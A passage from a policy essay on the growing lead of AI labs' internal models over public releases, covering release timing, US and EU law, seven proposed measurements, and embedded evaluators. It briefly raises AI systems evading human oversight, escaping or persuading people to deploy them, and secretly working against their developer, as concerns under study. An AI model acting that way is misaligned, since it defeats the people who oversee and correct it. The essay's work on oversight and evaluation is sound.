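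Delaney and Acharya describe the months before release as an "adaptation buffer" in which society can prepare. Outsiders can't use the model to prepare if only the lab's staff have access to it, so Delaney and Acharya want labs to give cyber defenders early access, perhaps with government help.

AI Futures Notes considers an extreme version of this idea. A lab worried only about misuse over the next few years might do best never to sell a frontier model, so that defenders always had much stronger tools than attackers. But this would be expensive and require great discipline. If the lab later gave in and released its best model, society would face a sudden jump in AI capability without having had a chance to prepare.

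Withholding a model also keeps it from rival labs, and the author thinks that helping rivals may be the biggest drawback of public release. The lead is worth protecting if the lab uses it to test carefully, but nobody is safer if the lab just moves faster. In 2026, the best public models were also usually only weeks ahead, and a lab can sell access to a model while blocking research requests.

Finally, the author concedes that delaying release could be a useful step towards delaying internal use. Events later in 2026 gave this some support. OpenAI paused some training around the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed a training run. However, the same safety worries could have caused both kinds of delay without one leading to the other.

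### Releasing a model before using it for research

In a footnote, the essay proposes that companies release any model that could fully or nearly automate AI research before using it for their own research, the reverse of the usual order. The model's first users would then be people doing ordinary work, where its failures would do less damage than they would in building its successor. The author adds that if a model is too risky for anyone to use, it may also be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

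This would remove the release delay for AI research, where a gap matters most to the argument. It would also give labs a commercial reason to build safeguards quickly, because their own researchers would be waiting too.

The rule would be hard to apply, though. Staff often use early copies of a model before its training ends, so someone would have to decide which use counts as research. A lab that followed the rule alone would also be at a disadvantage, since its competitors would get the tool at least as early as its own researchers. A legal requirement for every lab would solve that problem. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before research use would partly achieve the rule's aim, but a lab could still keep the model from the public during the wait and afterwards.

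### Duties that begin at release

A law's effect on the gap can depend on when it first applies to a model. If a rule adds a month of work before a lab may sell a model, and staff use the model during that month, the gap grows by a month of the lab's progress. If the rule requires that work before anyone may use the model, including staff, the gap does not grow.

A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is a clear example of a rule tied to release. According to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, it would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A company that used its model only internally would break the law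 by refusing a request, but the ban would not apply to it.

AI Futures Notes raises the concern that holding companies liable for harm their models cause would have a similar effect, because internal use doesn't cause direct harm. California's lawsuit over one of the OpenAI break-ins has weakened that assumption, since it shows that a lab can face legal claims over models it runs internally.

### California and New York

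The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By the time these developers deploy a new model, they must publish a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so a limited release to a few partners counts. The public can therefore learn about a model's risks well before it can buy the model. But the definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a company might describe a partner's work that way.

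AI Futures Notes lists SB 53 among the rules that could delay public release, but any delay is probably small. The law sets no waiting period and requires no official approval, and a company can include the report the law requires in its system card, which the large labs already publish.

SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review their safeguards before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They submit these summaries through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

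These duties don't lengthen the release delay, since they apply whether or not the company ever sells the model. They also don't restrict internal use, beyond requiring the company to follow its own published safety framework. The public learns little from them, and a lab that never released its best model would not have to publish a report on it.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's rules, including the definition of deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act adds a rule that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The rule applies even to a company that sells nothing, but the statement only has to identify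 the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, not its models.

The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fines alone wouldn't deter a large lab.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10^25 calculations as posing systemic risk by default, a tenth of the threshold the American states use. To sell such models in Europe, developers must test them and reduce their risks. In theory a lab could respond by delaying only its European release, which would put European customers further behind than American ones.

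It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses. Kwon and Casper point out that the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company sells a model or puts it into service, but defines putting into service to include a company's own use. A lab whose model writes code for the next model could say that it is still doing research, and a regulator could answer that the lab has put the model into service.

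The Code of Practice, which the EU approved in 2025 as a guide to how developers can comply, is meant to close this loophole. Companies that sign it agree to manage risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But each company decides how much risk is acceptable, and it only has to write a detailed report on a model when it puts the model on the market. So as of January 2026, European regulators would mostly see a general description of a company's safety process for its internal models, and little about what those models could do.

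| Rule | Required at release | Required for internal use | Who sees the internal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (proposed) | Full compliance | Code, data and weights on request | Department of Energy, if it knows to ask |
| California's SB 53 | Public risk report | Safety framework and quarterly summaries | Public sees the framework, state office sees the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Public risk report | As in California, plus registration | Public sees the framework, state office sees the rest |
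| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Detailed model report | Safety framework and incident reports | EU regulators |

### What the laws leave unclear

Neither American state defines "extensive" internal use. It could refer to the number of users, the amount of computing or the importance of the work. Because staff usually start using a model gradually, a company has a lot of freedom to decide when the duty begins.

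Internal models also change more often than products, because no customer needs them to stay the same. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then adjusts it daily in February, including by connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do far more, but each change was too small to count as significant under the company's own criteria. The regulator receives no test data, so it might not learn this from the next quarterly summary. Employees might be the only people who know. California protects employees who report such dangers, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

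By late November 2026, New York had opened its registration portal, its attorney general had announced a unit to enforce AI law, and state guidance had set quarterly deadlines for the summaries on internal use, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The state is also funding a centre to evaluate advanced AI independently, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that an Illinois law will require independent safety audits from the start of 2027. Audits could help check companies' claims if auditors can examine internal models as well as released ones. The final text of New York's law still doesn't define extensive use, but the office that enforces it can write further rules.

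Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on it for important work or has removed its safeguards. Regulators would have to trust companies to report this honestly. Duties that apply once a company uses a set amount of computing to run a model would be easier to check, but they might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

Stronger enforcement could also widen the gap by accident. One penalty Kwon and Casper mention is barring a company from releasing models until it can show that it is following the rules on internal use. Unless regulators also stopped the internal use, the company's staff would keep working with its best model while customers waited.

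## Which measurements would show the internal lead growing

Seven measurements could show whether the lead of internal models over public ones is growing. None is reliable alone, because each can change for reasons unrelated to the lead, and a lab could make most of them look better than they are.

| What to measure | Reading that suggests a growing lead | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first serious internal use to public release | Longer waits, or equal waits at a faster pace | The lab, or anyone if it publishes both dates |
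| Benchmark scores with and without unreleased models | The best internal model moves further above the best public one | The lab and evaluators it lets in |
| Log-perplexity of internal and released models | The distance between them widens | The lab |
| Speed on the same tasks with internal and public models | The ratio rises from one experiment to the next | Experimenters with the lab's help |
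| Internal agents' share of the computing that runs models | The share rises | The lab and evaluators, and investors very roughly |
| AI research requests that public models refuse or handle badly | Public models stop improving at research | Anyone with an account |
| Jumps between successive public models | More points for each month between releases | Anyone |

### How long outsiders wait

Measuring the release delay requires a start date for internal use. METR used the day when most Anthropic employees could use a model. A lab could make that date later by giving a new model to only a hundred researchers, even if they did most of the work on its successor. A date that would be harder to manipulate is the day the model first did a fixed share, perhaps a tenth, of the work of the lab's research agents, but only the lab's logs contain that date.

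The average delay before release should also count models that are still unreleased. Suppose a lab released three models after two, three and two months of internal use, and has been using a fourth for nine months. The average delay is 2.3 months for the released models but four months for all four, and the second figure will keep rising until the fourth model is released.

A government review or slow work on safeguards can lengthen the delay before a model's release even if the lab doesn't want to keep a lead. A short delay can also mislead. As Brinsa points out, the time between generations could shrink while a lab's lead over the people assessing its risks grows. A lab could also sell a weaker version under the same name. The few known delays got shorter between 2023 and late 2026, so they don't indicate a growing lead, but this measurement would miss a lead that grew because progress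 sped up.

### Scores with and without unreleased models

A lab can give the same tests to its best internal model and the best publicly available model, and record the difference in points. The difference jumps when the lab finishes a model and drops when it releases one, so an average over a year is much more useful than a single reading.

METR's study of Anthropic came closest to measuring the internal lead, but it compared growth rates, not the distance between models. Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose as newer models entered the data. Thezvi recalls that the system card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 in later estimates. Public estimates would lag in this way if the internal lead were growing. But all three figures fit within METR's margin of error, so the rise is only weak evidence.

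A model usually scores higher with a larger budget per task. If a lab spends $100 per task on its internal model and $10 on the public one, some of the difference in scores comes from the budget. METR saw how much Anthropic's agents spent on sample tasks, so an evaluator with similar access could correct for this.

A lab that wanted the gap to look small could test an early version of its internal model, or drop the tests on which that model does best. Outsiders would struggle to notice this in Anthropic's index, which relies mostly on private tests. An evaluator could guard against this by choosing the tests in advance and keeping them the same from year to year.

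### Distance in log-perplexity

The useful log-perplexity measurement is the gap between a lab's newest pre-trained model and the one behind its best product, on the same text and with the same tokenizer. OpenAI's curve shows its next internal model ahead of GPT-6.2, but a single measurement of the gap can't show whether it is growing. Ajeya Cotra of METR hopes other companies will publish their scores, and Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to do so. He doesn't mind if the scores can't be compared between labs at first, because progress within one family of models matters most.

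The measured improvement depends on the test text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that a single test set mixes many kinds of language, and they score models on 546 kinds separately. Suppose a new model improves by 0.06 on code and not at all on ordinary prose. Its score improves by 0.048 on a test set that is 80% code and 20% prose, but by only 0.012 if those proportions are reversed. A lab could pick whichever text gave the result it wanted, so it should publish a separate score for each kind.

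Some gap is also normal, since a newly pre-trained model isn't ready to sell. Pachocki warns that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, according to Mint. A wider gap is therefore a good reason to look for new abilities in the internal model, but weak evidence that the lab's researchers work faster.

### The same job with two models

The uplift gap is the closest to what both sides are arguing about, and the hardest to measure. METR's experiment with a fixed research task has the right design because it randomly assigned people to models, but customers could buy both of those models. A lab could run the same experiment with its best internal model and the best public one, and repeat it with new tasks every few months. If people finish 1.3 times as fast with the internal model in one round and 1.8 times as fast in the next, the lead has grown.

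Comparing a lab's staff with outsiders would mix up the effect of the model with the effect of the people. Staff may be better engineers, and they know how to get the most out of the model, so they would probably be faster even if outsiders had the same model.

Surveys cost less but provide much weaker evidence. The twelvefold gain in Anthropic's Slack polls is about double the uplift from Mythos 5. Taken at face value, that would suggest an uplift gap of about a factor of two, but METR gave the polls little weight.

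Staff may also mean different things by "twelve times as productive". Redwood Research offers a clearer definition. A fourfold gain means the company would be equally happy keeping its AI or giving it up and having its technical staff get four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Staff would still have to guess, but they would all be estimating the same quantity.

A lab could make the uplift gap look small by choosing short coding jobs that the public model already does well, or large by choosing jobs with a clear score, where the newest models do best.

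### Computing power for internal agents

If a lab's own agents, rather than its customers, account for a growing share of the computing used to run its models, the lab is probably getting more out of those models relative to everyone else. METR saw how much Anthropic spent on running its agents over time, but the figures aren't public. Anthropic's prospectus gives a rougher measure because it combines internal agents with training and research. By that measure, customers' share had been falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI.

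The share can rise even if staff and customers use the same model, so it is better evidence about an uplift gap than about a capability gap. It can also rise because a price increase drives customers away or because agents start answering customer emails. To rule this out, the lab would have to report how much of the agents' computing goes to AI research.

A lab could have a large internal lead while using only a small share of its computing to run automated researchers. In Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, that share is about 6%, even though the company's internal models are far ahead. A lab could also lower the reported share by counting agents' work as training, since agents produce data that the next model learns from. An evaluator would need the underlying records to catch this.

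### Research requests that public models refuse

Outsiders can measure this without a lab's permission. A tester could write a few hundred AI research requests, send the same ones to each new public model and count the refusals. Keeping the requests the same is important because customers stop asking for things that a model refuses, so the share of all traffic that the lab blocks would fall even if the lab had not relaxed its rules.

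Refusal rates alone can't show how far public models trail internal ones, because a lab can also weaken a model's research ability in training, as Anthropic did with its 5.2 models. Suppose a lab's first public model refuses 30 of 100 research requests and solves 40 of the others, while its next model refuses none but solves only 42. If the unrestricted internal version of the second model solves 80, the public version is 38 problems behind, even though the refusal rate has fallen from 30% to zero.

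Filters meant for other subjects can block AI research by mistake. To check for this, a tester could pair requests that need the same skill, such as speeding up a weather simulation and speeding up language model training. If the model does the first well but refuses the second or does it badly, the lab is probably limiting AI research specifically.

A count of refusals would probably have made Fable 5.2 look more open than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had added a new restriction.

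### Jumps between public releases

If a lab withholds a much stronger model and later sells it, customers see a sudden jump in ability. The size of that jump has to be judged against the time since the last release. On Epoch AI's index, the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 was about 1.8 points a month, while the best public models from all labs were gaining about 1.2.

That could mean Anthropic's internal lead was growing in early 2026, but the unusually big training run behind Mythos or a new training method could also explain it.

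Jumps in public capability come too late to be much of a warning, because the release that reveals the lead also reduces it. A lab can hide its lead by releasing small improvements. If its internal model is 20 points ahead, it can sell four versions, each five points better than the last, while its researchers keep improving the internal model. A lab that never sells its best model never produces a jump. Smooth public progress is therefore almost no evidence against a large internal lead.

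### Tests for whether automation is the cause

All of these measurements could rise for reasons other than automation. Automation could widen the gap in two ways, by speeding up progress and by creating a motive to withhold models, and each needs a separate test.

A rough calculation shows how much automation could widen the gap by speeding up progress. Suppose a lab gains 15 points a year and releases each model after six months, so its gap is 7.5 points. If its progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, like Anthropic's, the gap grows to about 14.3 points. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, as METR guesses for Anthropic, the lab would have progressed 1.18 times as fast without it, and the gap would have been about 8.9 points. Automation would then account for 5.4 of the 6.8 extra points. If AI caused only 40% of the speed-up, automation would account for 2.7. The result depends almost entirely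 on AI's share of the speed-up, which METR could only guess.

A good test for withholding is whether the lab holds back research ability in particular. Someone with access to the internal and public versions of a model could compare them field by field. The largest differences should be in hacking and biology if the lab fears misuse, and in designing and training models if it wants to protect its research. Anthropic limited its 5.2 models in research as well as in hacking and biology. The research limit is the clearest public sign so far of a lab withholding research ability, though Anthropic restricted a released model rather than refusing to release one.

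Another test is whether the lab is withholding its model for competitive reasons. Its public statements are weak evidence because safety sounds better than self-interest, though Anthropic did call its June research block a competitive safeguard. The lab's response when a rival catches up is better evidence. A lab protecting its research advantage would probably release its model within weeks of a rival selling an equally good one, because it would have little advantage left. A lab worried about misuse would be more likely to wait until its safeguards were ready. This isn't conclusive, since even a cautious lab might see no point in withholding something people could buy elsewhere.

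Finally, if automation is the cause, the gap should grow most at the labs that have automated the most. This would be a strong test with more labs and better data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement, and the labs don't agree. Anthropic counts the share of work that Claude leads, while OpenAI describes the kind of task its "research intern" can finish. The most automated labs are also likely to have the most money and chips, which could speed up their progress anyway. With only about five leading labs, one unusual lab could determine the result.

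A better test would follow each lab over several years to see whether its gap widens after its use of automation rises. This was impossible in late 2026. METR's study gave a rough starting point for Anthropic, but there was no comparable study of OpenAI or Google.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Most of these measurements require someone inside the company. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside experts as embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

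Six days later, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would be able to watch models being trained, talk to staff and follow decisions about how to build and deploy models. If they get this access, they could learn why a lab withheld a model, which outsiders otherwise have to infer from the lab's behaviour.

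Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*, METR has assigned six people, and Anthropic's staff can share almost everything with them except user data, legal information and details of how the models are built. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can ask it to remove material only in categories they have defined beforehand. Anthropic had wider power over METR's study of research speed, from which it could remove anything that wasn't public.

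The METR team could probably find out when staff began using a model, how it compares with public models and how much the agents cost to run. The public might still not get the numbers, because several of the seven measurements depend on computing and training information, which Anthropic gives as an example of what it considers too commercially sensitive to share.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The details come from Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

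| Organisation | What it will examine | Length and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first, with a broader study of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for bad behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results about models that are only internal |
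| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

None of these projects measures the gap between internal and public models. A second Transluce study, planned for early 2027, comes closest because it is meant to cover how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions.

Critics doubt that this is the access Altman promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could help show when staff first used a model and what they do with it. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships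 with evaluators. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful because readers would at least know that something was missing.

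Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. The same method would work for the gap between internal and public models. A lab could claim, for example, that over the past year its best internal model was on average no more than eight points above the best public one. An evaluator could confirm or reject this without publishing any internal score, so the lab would have less reason to redact the result. The evaluator would have to choose the tests, though, or the lab could make the claim true by choosing easy ones.

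### Risk reports and leaks

Companies' risk reports can fill some of the gaps, but readers can't check most of the evidence in them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, none of them fully public. The public version of the August report made the speed-up seem smaller than the private version given to METR did. A change in wording between reports may therefore reflect a choice about what to disclose as much as a change inside the lab.

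Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company has written a second safety document with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If labs move their commitments into documents like this, risk reports may become less useful for tracking internal models.

Leaks about internal models are most useful when they contain something checkable, such as the date staff got a model. Claims that an internal model is "far more powerful" are much harder to use, because the source may have seen only the model's best results. A lab can also discourage leaks. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, reportedly over how they shared information with outside evaluators, and Mowshowitz thinks this could make other staff more reluctant to talk. Fewer leaks could therefore mean that the lab is hiding less or that its employees are more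 afraid.

Congress could get better evidence than these sources provide. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that it subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi wants legislators to read METR's full report. That report covers one company up to October 2026, so Congress would need similar reports from other labs, repeated over time, to see whether the gap was growing and whether automation was responsible.
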